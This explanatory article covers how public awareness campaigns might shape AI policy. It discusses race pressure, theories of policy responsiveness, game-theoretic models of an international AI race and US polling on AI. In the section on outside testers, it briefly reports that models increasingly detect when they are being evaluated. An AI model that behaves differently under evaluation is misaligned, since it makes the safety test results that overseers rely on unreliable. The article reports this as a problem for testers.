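# Public awareness and advocacy as a route to AI governance

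## How public awareness is supposed to change AI policy

Public advocacy on artificial intelligence (AI) tries to change what governments require of AI developers by changing what ordinary people know about the technology, how much they care about it and what they ask of politicians. Some campaigners want to halt the training of more capable systems, while others want compulsory tests before release or limits on military use. Most of them believe that companies and states hurry because their rivals do, that none can easily slow down alone, and that the push for restraint therefore has to come from governments that answer to voters.

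### Race pressure

Race pressure is the incentive to develop or deploy AI faster, or with less caution, because a rival company or state may get ahead. A developer can face this pressure even if it would prefer to move more slowly. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem, because a developer that delays bears all the losses from the delay while everyone benefits from the added safety. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a model in which the problem gets worse as more firms join the race.

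Commercial competition is one reason outside testers have less time to check new AI models for dangers. Before a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) puts a new model on sale, outside specialists often check whether it could, for example, break into computer networks or help somebody build a biological weapon. Some of these testers now get days for work that used to take weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often share one connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can finish a thorough evaluation. They are in a poor position to complain because the companies grant access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR. Testing has also become harder because computing costs for large tests have risen and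 models increasingly detect that they are being evaluated, which makes the results harder to interpret.

Militaries fear that a rival state will deploy AI first. The US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, built a strategy around this fear in January. The Secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the goals its makers intend. Hegseth asked for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and let a monthly board waive any requirement not set by statute.

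Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, applied the same reasoning to one supplier. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* recounts an interview in which he argued that the military needed more autonomy in drones and missile defence because rivals like China could build the same. Anthropic would not allow the use of its chatbot Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's terms, and the department cut Anthropic off from defence work. The dispute combined military and commercial pressure, because Anthropic lost a customer that its competitors were ready to supply with the same kind of product.

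### From a message to a developer's decision

Campaigners who turn to the public count on a long chain of events:

1. A message about AI reaches people.
2. They understand it.
3. Their opinion changes.
4. The issue becomes salient, so that it weighs with them against other issues.
5. They act on it, or vote on it.
6. Officials respond.
7. Officials make a rule.
8. Developers behave differently.

A campaign can succeed at one link and fail at the next. If, for illustration, each link had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the previous one had held, the chance of all eight holding would be about 17 per cent. Real campaigns are less orderly. Politicians sometimes act before voters do because they expect a mood to spread, and some activists bypass the state, like the hunger strikers in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* who aimed their protest at AI companies.

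Advocates can publish a message without reaching the public, and people who do see it may not understand it. When CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, checked who liked its LinkedIn posts, it found mostly people from its own community, one of its co-founders reports in *The invisible side of AI governance*. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, where one placard demanded a pause from anyone not "consistently candid". The phrase makes sense only to people who remember how OpenAI's board explained its dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, the same CeSIA co-founder recalls ministerial meetings held after Anthropic's model Mythos had made news for its hacking ability. People there recognized the danger of cyberattacks, or suspected hype, but did not go on to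 consider that humans might lose control of such systems.

An opinion here is what a person thinks about AI when asked, for example that the law should make companies test a model before release. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes opinions from feelings and behaviour, because none of the three translates directly into another. Opinions also tend to shift only slightly. *The current bottleneck is political will*, by a co-founder of CeSIA, cites research on deep canvassing, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted opinion by an average of about 0.08 standard deviations. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to roughly the 53rd. The co-founder infers that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing. This is a stretch, since householders and government advisers are very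 different audiences, but it gives some reason to expect that campaigners will have to repeat themselves.

Some apparent changes of mind are framing effects, which are changes in stated opinion caused by which aspect of an issue a message stresses. A pollster might describe compulsory safety testing to half a sample as a check on dangerous products, and to the other half as a delay that could let China catch up. Any difference in support between the halves is a framing effect. The second description uses a competition frame, which presents AI as a contest between states. Dreksler and colleagues warn that survey results on AI depend heavily on this sort of framing.

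Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and it is separate from their opinion on the issue. A voter may favour strict rules on AI and still choose a candidate based on rents and hospitals. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports that only about 1 per cent of Americans name AI when Gallup asks them for the most important problem without offering a list. Salience can rise even when a campaign is unpopular. Insulate Britain, a British protest group, angered the public by blocking major roads. Transformer reports that researchers at Social Change Lab nonetheless credit the group with raising the profile of home insulation, which they say let more moderate groups win policy changes.

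Concerned people then have to act, but protests so far have been small. The San Francisco protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development, has said that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that legislators care little about the few thousand votes inside a movement. He says they treat the movement as a sign of wider public opinion, and discount it if they suspect that organisers manufactured it. Officials also hear from industry, usually more often. The lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

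Officials who respond to public pressure can still adopt the wrong rule. Many policies would satisfy a public that wants "AI regulation", and Leicht expects officials to pick ones that do little about the dangers campaigners have in mind. A recent G7 meeting fits that worry. Child safety came first among AI risks, and loss of control was not in the ministers' declaration.

Finally, the rule has to apply to developers and be enforced. According to *The invisible side of AI governance*, the European Union's AI Act does not cover military systems or models that a company uses only internally, and its effect elsewhere depends on whether Commission officials are willing to issue fines. Voluntary promises bind developers even less. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI,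 Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The institute campaigns for strict controls and several of its reviewers share its fears, but anyone can check this finding by comparing the published commitments with the earlier versions.

### Stopping the race or winning it

People who learn that companies and states are racing towards powerful AI may want to stop the race, or they may want their own side to win it. Most environmental campaigners do not face this problem, because people who learn that a factory is poisoning a river do not usually want it to speed up production.

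The second reaction has already had consequences. Early safety researchers avoided publicity partly because they feared it would start a race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) warned a wide readership about uncontrollable AI, but it also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, as Transformer notes. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, has argued that when advocates raise awareness without a concrete proposal, the energy goes into racing and new laboratories. *The current bottleneck is political will* concedes part of this but replies that campaigners now have specific requests to accompany the warning, such as enforcement of the EU's code of practice for AI developers. That reply works for listeners who already lean towards restraint, but much less well for those who fear a rival more than the technology.

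The same person can want AI development to slow down and still want to stay ahead of foreign rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" and called for slower progress through coordination that would preserve the American lead. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) repeated the call to slow down but rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Hegseth also begins with foreign rivals, but he concludes that the military should speed up. Knowing about the race therefore does little by itself to determine whether people favor restraint. To create demand for restraint, a message also has to convince people that hurrying is more dangerous than coming second, or that the rival would slow down too.

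### The public route and the expert route

Outside advocacy applies public pressure, for example through media campaigns, petitions, elections and protests like the one in San Francisco. Inside advocacy persuades officials privately through lobbying, briefings and drafting. CeSIA did this when it worked on the questionnaire that developers answer under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, and made sure it covered whistleblower protection. Many groups do both. ControlAI, a campaign group, has briefed more than 140 British lawmakers and also works to build public pressure on them.

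Campaigners for a pause and some safety researchers favour the public route. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, but Soares has since toured with their book and spoken at the San Francisco protest. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) urges worried employees of AI companies to speak out for a ban on artificial general intelligence. The main reason for seeking public support is to gain power. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that arguments will never match the industry's money and influence unless organised constituencies back them.

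Leicht prefers expert work, with help from groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as young people. He thinks that a mass movement would have to recruit people through concerns about jobs and the environment and dislike of technology companies, that it would drift towards those causes, and that experts would lose credibility whenever its members behaved badly. The CeSIA co-founder wants far more advocacy overall but argues that aiming it at officials is more efficient, because two or three people in the French executive matter more for AI policy than the whole parliament.

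Insiders' gains have proved fragile. They won transparency requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump rescinded the order. Leicht credits popular opposition with helping to defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, so he accepts that public opinion can move legislators. But he objects to organised movement-building, which he thinks would make genuine concern look fake.

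### Evidence for each link

No single kind of study covers every step from public awareness to AI policy. Political theory offers reasons why officials might respond to the public in some conditions and ignore it in others. The empirical work divides roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Links it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys | Awareness, opinion, salience | They record attitudes at one moment and seldom show what changed them |
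| Randomised experiments and campaigners' message tests | Understanding and opinion; sometimes small acts such as signing a petition | Researchers put the message in front of people, so the results say little about reach |
| Statistical studies of legislators | From public attention to official response | One event can move voters and legislators at the same time |
| Case studies of warnings, laws, elections and weapons campaigns | From public action to a rule | There are few cases, and each has many causes |
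| Company policies, test reports and enforcement decisions | From a rule to developers' behaviour | Companies control much of what outsiders see |

Credit is especially hard to assign towards the end of the chain, where private and public work overlap. *The invisible side of AI governance* lists policy outcomes as examples of what unseen work by insiders can achieve. A reader who works in French AI policy replied that CeSIA's actions seemed unlikely to have produced those outcomes. The co-founder answered that CeSIA had not been in most of the relevant meetings, and acknowledged that outside pressure may have created the conditions that allowed insiders to push at all.

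## Theories of public influence and of races

Campaigners who want voters to slow AI development assume that governments respond to voters, and that one responsive government can slow a race that includes other countries. Political scientists have studied the first assumption mostly through American spending and legislation. The second is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

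### The public as a thermostat

Few people have an exact amount of regulation in mind, but most can tell a pollster whether they want more or less than they have now. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, turned this into an equation:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the current level, and R is the public's relative preference, or how much more policy it wants. When officials supply more policy, R falls even if nobody has changed their mind about the right level, much as a heater switches off once the room is warm.

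Suppose the strictness of AI regulation is scored from 0 to 100. The public wants a level P* of 70 and current law provides a level P of 20, so R = P* − P is 50 and polls show strong demand for new rules. Congress then passes a testing law that raises P to 50, and R falls to 20. If Congress raised P further to 80, R would be −10 and voters would want some of the rules repealed. If P instead stayed at 50 and an accident raised P* to 90, R would rise to 40.

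A campaign can therefore lose support by succeeding, or because people mistake a weak law for a strong one. If the testing law raises P only to 30 but voters believe it raised P to 60, they will ask for 10 more points when the true gap is 40.

Wlezien tested the idea on federal budgets from 1977 to 1991. An annual survey asked Americans whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on various programmes, and he measured net support by subtracting the "too much" percentage from the "too little" percentage. A 1 per cent real rise in defence appropriations was associated with a 2.7-point fall in net support for more defence spending. For five areas of social spending as a group, the same rise was associated with a fall of only 0.18 points. Except for welfare, people hardly reacted to the budget of any single social area. Wlezien thinks this is probably because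 they hear so little about those budgets. The defence estimate rests on only 15 yearly observations, though it held up when he left out the years of the largest increases.

AI rules probably resemble individual social programmes more than the defence budget, because few voters follow the details. If so, public demand for regulation might not fall after a strict rule passes, and voters might also fail to notice when officials weaken one.

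Wlezien also found that the public's preferred level of defence spending followed its feelings about a rival. A ten-point rise in net dislike of the Soviet Union went with a rise of about 6.6 points in net support for defence spending that year and another 6 points the next. When this hostility raised the preferred defence budget, support for social spending fell. If fear of China works similarly, it could make people want more AI development and less regulation before Congress has done anything.

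### Whether policy follows the average citizen

While Wlezien tested the public's reaction to government, the best-known result on government's reaction to the public is discouraging for campaigners. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in US federal policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, and recorded which powerful interest groups took a side. They checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

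On its own, support among middle-income people predicted whether a policy was adopted, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page put all the actors into one statistical model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the same model, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Ordinary people still often get what they want, but on this analysis they get it because richer people want it too.

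Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, re-examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of the middle and the rich were on the same side in 1,594 of them, or 89.6 per cent. In the remaining 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The government did adopt a larger share of the new policies that only the rich favoured (37 per cent) than of those that only the middle favoured (26 per cent). Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that policy ends up roughly where it would if officials served the middle and ignored the affluent.

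Some of the evidence that middle-income people lack influence may come from the method. In earlier work, Gilens looked only at proposals on which income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (Enns 2026) argues that this selection produces Simpson's paradox, in which a trend present in each part of the data disappears when the parts are pooled. Proposals that the rich liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass, and, almost by construction, they also had lower support among the poor. Pooling them with the rest hides the relationship between poor people's support and adoption, even though adoption rises with their support in both parts.

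Enns checked this with simulated data in which rich and poor had equal influence (0.164 each). Gilens's method gave estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich. But Enns does not conclude that influence is equal. When he simulated data in which only one group had influence, his corrected method showed influence for both, because their preferences are so closely correlated. The 2014 article used a different model that included all the proposals. Enns objects that this model's results depend on an unverifiable assumption about shared measurement error. When he stopped dividing the public by income, both the public (3.11) and business groups (2.37) appeared to influence policy, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

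That comparison is closer to AI policy, where campaigners mostly face companies rather than affluent voters. Gilens and Page found almost no correlation (0.04) between what interest groups wanted and what average citizens wanted, so the public cannot count on lobbies to happen to share its views. American institutions also make it easier to block a law than to pass one. This usually favours companies that oppose new rules, but it worked against them in 2025, when industry needed Congress to pass a moratorium on state AI laws.

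### Quiet politics and open windows

Pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news, so all of these results concern fairly visible issues. The sociologist Paul Burstein concluded in a 2003 review of the research that public opinion affects policy more when an issue is salient, and that the effect remains when researchers account for interest groups. When salience is low, elites and institutions largely decide the outcome, according to work that *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites to argue for public mobilisation on AI.

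The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls the low-salience case "quiet politics". In his 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, he examined rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted, because voters were not watching and legislators relied on business for expertise. Executive pay was different because it angered people, which gave politicians a reason to act against managers' wishes. Technical complexity helps to keep an issue quiet. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) notes an older term, "board room politics", for complex issues that few people follow. The paper also found that public attention to AI tended to precede attention in Congress.

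Much AI policy fits this description, because officials and companies work out the details of evaluation standards and codes of practice in meetings that hardly anyone reports on. More public attention should weaken companies' advantage. But it could also weaken the safety specialists in those meetings, since they too depend on officials deferring to expertise. Culpepper's account therefore gives some support to outside advocacy on questions where industry dominates, and rather less where ministers already listen to a few trusted experts.

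Public attention also has to come at a useful time. John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, based on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington, describes three largely separate streams: problems, policies and politics. Problems get noticed through accidents or statistics. Specialists develop policies, often years before anyone asks for them. Politics changes with elections, organised pressure and the national mood. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and someone with a worked-out proposal can attach it to a current problem.

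A policy window can also open for faster development. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day that President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order. The problem was a strong Chinese model, the available policy was deregulation, and the political change was a new administration. Advocates of compulsory testing could have taken R1 as evidence that dangerous capabilities were spreading, but the government already favored deregulation.

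### The race as a game

Responsive officials still have to consider what a rival state will do. The table shows the payoffs for two states, A and B, that each decide whether to restrain AI development or race ahead. A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by racing. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

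Suppose that voters punish a government for racing, and let c be the political penalty. Racing is then worth 4 − c against a restrained rival and 2 − c against a racing one. Once c exceeds 1, restraint is dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the rival does. With a smaller penalty, such as c = 0.8, the government loses some votes but still races.

If A's public imposes a political penalty of 1.5 for racing and B's public imposes none, A restrains, because restraint gives it 3 rather than 2.5 if B restrains, and 1 rather than 0.5 if B races. B still races, so A gets 1, down from 2 before the campaign, and B gets 4. On these payoffs, a fully successful campaign in one country leaves that country strategically worse off than a failed one. People who cite China as a reason not to regulate are making essentially this argument, and it is a good argument if the payoffs are right.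 Campaigners can respond by looking for a comparable political penalty in the rival country, which is hard where there are no free elections, or by disputing the payoffs.

AI safety advocates mostly dispute the payoffs. Suppose they persuade both governments that a state racing alone could lose control of what it builds, so that winning alone is worth only 2.5 instead of 4. Set c back to zero. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint (3 against 2.5), while racing is still the best reply to racing (2 against 1). The choice depends on p, the probability that the rival restrains:

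- Restraint is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p.
- Racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p.

Restraint is at least as good when 1 + 2p ≥ 2 + 0.5p, which means that p must be at least 2/3.

The same campaign may also teach people how powerful AI could become, which can make falling behind look worse. If the payoff for restraining while the rival races drops from 1 to 0, restraint is worth only 3p and the threshold rises to 0.8. A government that thinks its rival has a 70 per cent chance of restraining would hold back before this change and race after it, even though it is no less worried about the technology.

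Other changes of belief move the threshold too.

| Racing alone | Both race | Falling behind | Restraint is the best choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Never |
| 2.5 | 2 | 1 | If p is at least 2/3 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0 | If p is at least 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | If p is at least 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Always |

The last row describes someone who thinks a race between two states would be worse than letting the other side go ahead alone. That person can favour unilateral restraint without trusting the rival at all. Someone who fears an authoritarian victory most, as Dario Amodei appears to when he rejects a pause, considers falling behind worse than a mutual race. The two may agree that racing is dangerous but disagree about unilateral restraint.

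Domestic pressure is also more useful once racing looks dangerous. With the payoffs in the second row, a political penalty of only 0.5 lowers the required probability from 2/3 to 1/3. Measures that let each state check on the other, as inspections did in some nuclear agreements, help by raising p.

The numbers are illustrative, and the thresholds depend on how large they are as well as how they rank. Real governments choose repeatedly, so one can show restraint for a while and see whether the other does the same.

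### Bargaining abroad and at home

States can try to raise p by negotiating. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described such talks as "two-level games", in which leaders bargain with each other and must also win approval at home. He called the set of agreements that would get domestic approval a "win-set". A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

Suppose a treaty limiting the training of very capable models could range in strictness from 0 to 10. If the US Senate would accept anything from 2 to 5, and the Chinese leadership anything from 4 to 8, they could agree on a treaty between 4 and 5. If American voters grow more worried about AI and the Senate's upper limit rises to 7, the range of possible agreement widens to between 4 and 7. If voters instead grow more worried about China and the limit falls to 3, no treaty would be acceptable to both sides, even if the negotiators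 want one.

A narrow win-set can also be a bargaining advantage, because a negotiator can truthfully say that the legislature will reject anything more generous. Public demand for strict limits could help a government hold out for them. If the public refuses any limits on its own country, its government gains similar leverage to resist them, but risks getting no agreement.

Putnam also thought that words and pressure from abroad could shift opinion inside a country, an effect he called "reverberation". Transformer's article gives a small example. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark,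 but it suggests how language meant for American voters can narrow what Chinese officials will accept.

### Whether talk of a race causes one

Some researchers argue that describing AI development as a race can create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of both this rhetoric and an actual race, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as companies' competition for scarce researchers and China's stated ambition to lead in AI.

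The game shows how talk could start a race. Suppose each government needs p to be at least 2/3 to restrain itself and puts it at 0.75, so both restrain. Politicians in one country then spend a year describing the other as seeking supremacy, and their government's estimate falls to 0.6, so it starts to race. The rival sees this, lowers its own estimate and races too, which makes the politicians' description appear correct.

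In a passage that Transformer quotes, Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The article's evidence is mainly about China. The Chinese government's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed AI plan, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But a published plan is weak evidence of a government's intentions, and low spending could reflect a shortage of chips and capital rather than a lack of ambition. The article also draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it does not independently confirm his view.

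One objection to the self-fulfilling account is that naming a real race does not cause it. Graylin criticises much of Washington's account in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, but still writes that the competition and its risks are real. And if the payoff for racing alone is 4, each state races whatever it believes about the other, so speeches make no difference. The self-fulfilling account can be right only if the payoffs favour holding back when a state trusts its rival.

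The history of the atomic bomb partly supports each side. According to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), the United States went ahead despite worries about catastrophe partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building its own bomb. The American programme was secret, so public rhetoric was hardly necessary. Yet Germany never came close to a bomb, and the belief that it might was enough to drive the work. Governments can evidently race because they misjudge a rival, whether they are misled by speeches or by intelligence reports.

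Public rhetoric probably matters more for AI, because companies develop it in the open and cite the rivalry with China when they ask for favours. Transformer reports that OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and gave competition with China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. This shows that the story of a race is useful to a company, but not that it is false.

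Campaigners can hardly explain race pressure without describing a race, but they can choose which race to describe. The title of a later article by Ó hÉigeartaigh, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, places the race within one country, where a single legislature could bind all the competitors.

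## Surveys of public opinion on AI and the AI race

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. When the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64 per cent thought so and 8 per cent thought development was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Subtracting the second figure from the first, much as Wlezien did for budgets, gives 56 points of net demand for a slower pace. This doesn't measure how much slower people want development to be, because someone who would like a few months' delay and someone who would close the laboratories for good would both answer "too fast".

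### How worried people are

Other pollsters get similar figures. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports 63 per cent for February 2026, and YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in early May. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did, while 19 per cent said the pace was about right and 2 per cent said it was too slow. In the AP-NORC poll, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right, and "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" together covered 99 per cent of the sample (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The "too fast" share is nearly the same in the Pew and AP-NORC polls. Although the two polls were seven months apart, this suggests that people without a firm view mostly choose "about right" or "too slow" when they have no easy way to say they are unsure.

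Answers vary more when surveys ask whether AI is good or bad. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, all with randomly recruited samples of US adults. Critics outnumbered enthusiasts in all five, but the share with a favourable view depended on the poll. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose, leaving 52 per cent more concerned than excited and 9 per cent more excited than concerned. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 34 per cent said AI would do more good than harm and 55 per cent said it would do more harm than good. Strong feelings were mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey, for example, 17 per cent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent called it extremely good.

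It is harder to say whether concern is still growing. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, worried people outnumbered excited people by about two to one, compared with more than five to one in June 2026. Some of that change may come from the wording, because in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave speech and picture recognition as examples. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives two figures from between those dates. The share of US adults who were more concerned than excited was 38 per cent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and 52 per cent in August 2023. In June 2026, after almost three more years of warnings from campaigners and researchers, it was again 52 per cent.

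Opinion may still have moved within parts of the public. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives had this worry in 2023. By 2026, 61 per cent of liberals had it, while the figure for conservatives had barely changed, at 44 per cent. The parties may also be diverging on the speed of AI development. In a YouGov poll at the end of May 2026, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll four months later, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. By then President Trump had argued against slowing down because China might gain an advantage, which could have swayed his supporters. But YouGov polls volunteers and AP-NORC polls a random sample, so the gap may have widened less than these figures suggest. A widening gap would make it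 harder for campaigners to get major laws through Congress, where they usually need votes from both parties.

Answers about human extinction depend even more on wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans in September were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll from the same month in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. When the online magazine The Argument asked voters in early summer whether extinction from AI was likely, 27 per cent said it was. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent could be somewhat concerned, call extinction a real possibility and still think it unlikely. Campaigners tend to quote the largest figure, which includes many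 people who expect things to turn out all right.

More people worry about the misuse of AI than about loss of control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. A campaign about loss of control therefore has to compete with a more familiar fear of criminals, governments and companies. Distrust of companies might help the campaign, since 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI firms.

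American opinion on AI is not typical of the world. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about AI's future effects. Dreksler and colleagues' review of earlier surveys found that people in China and India were often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. A campaign in China to create a political penalty for racing to develop AI would therefore face a more optimistic public as well as the absence of free elections.

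### How much Americans want to lead

Americans can think AI is being developed too fast and still care which country leads. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 people that spring. On a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 72 per cent rated US leadership in AI at 6 or higher. The same share rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or higher. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, concluded that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win.

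A year later, support for US leadership in AI appeared much weaker. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* found that 43 per cent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34 per cent called it somewhat important, and 22 per cent called it not too important or not at all important.

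Most of the difference between 72 and 43 per cent comes from the different cut-offs the two organisations used. RAND's total includes the 15 per cent of respondents who gave a 6 or 7. Counting only the 9s and 10s would reduce it to about 45 per cent, close to Pew's figure. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" group to the 43 per cent gives 77 per cent, a little above RAND's total. Opinion could also have cooled between the surveys, since RAND's fieldwork came within months of the shock over DeepSeek's R1 model, but the gap can be explained without such a change.

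Neither organisation asked people to weigh leadership against other goals, and a respondent can call any number of goals important. AP-NORC came closer by asking about six priorities for government policy on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to the economy and the environment, and about half to technological innovation. Competing with countries like China came last, although slightly under half still rated it that highly. This fits Pew's 43 per cent well and counts against RAND's conclusion that the public sees winning as a top national priority.

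The desire to lead in AI is strongest among older people and Republicans. In Pew's survey, 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. So did 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats. Men and graduates also placed more importance on it than women and people without a degree.

Few Americans believe that their country is ahead in AI. Pew found that 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in developing it, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and 18 per cent rated the two about equal. The remaining third were not sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China ahead (43 per cent against 30), and women more likely than men (41 against 31), but Democrats and women cared less about leading. These are group averages, so they cannot show whether the individuals who think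 China is ahead care less about leading. They do suggest that telling people their country is behind will not automatically make them want to race.

RAND also looked at familiarity with AI, which bears more directly on awareness campaigns. People who said they knew more about applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars rated US leadership as more important, even after RAND adjusted for sex, education and age. If learning about AI makes people want their country to lead, awareness campaigns could intensify the race. But the link may not be causal, since people who like technology probably both use it more and value it more. Knowing how to use a chatbot is also very different from knowing why companies cut short their safety tests. More familiar respondents were no more worried about China taking the lead, and RAND inferred that they mainly wanted to benefit from a promising technology.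 A campaigner talking to such people might do better to explain what they could lose through careless development than to argue about Chinese intentions.

### When safety and the lead conflict

Pollsters can ask trade-off questions, which make respondents choose between two goals. When the choice is between AI safety and either speed or leadership, more respondents nearly always choose safety.

The AI Policy Institute, a US group that campaigns for caution in AI development, ran the oldest of these polls, interviewing 1,040 Americans in June 2024. TIME published the results. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* covers a survey from March 2025. A Fox News poll asked voters to choose between care and speed. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports the answers to a similar question in Quinnipiac's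 September poll.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Competitive answer | Cautious | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Use the US advantage to stop any country building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and tests | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% | 23% |
| Change Research, 2025 | Strict rules, even if they slow innovation | Fewer rules, even if AI becomes riskier | 62% | 20% |
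| Fox News | Careful development to manage risks | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
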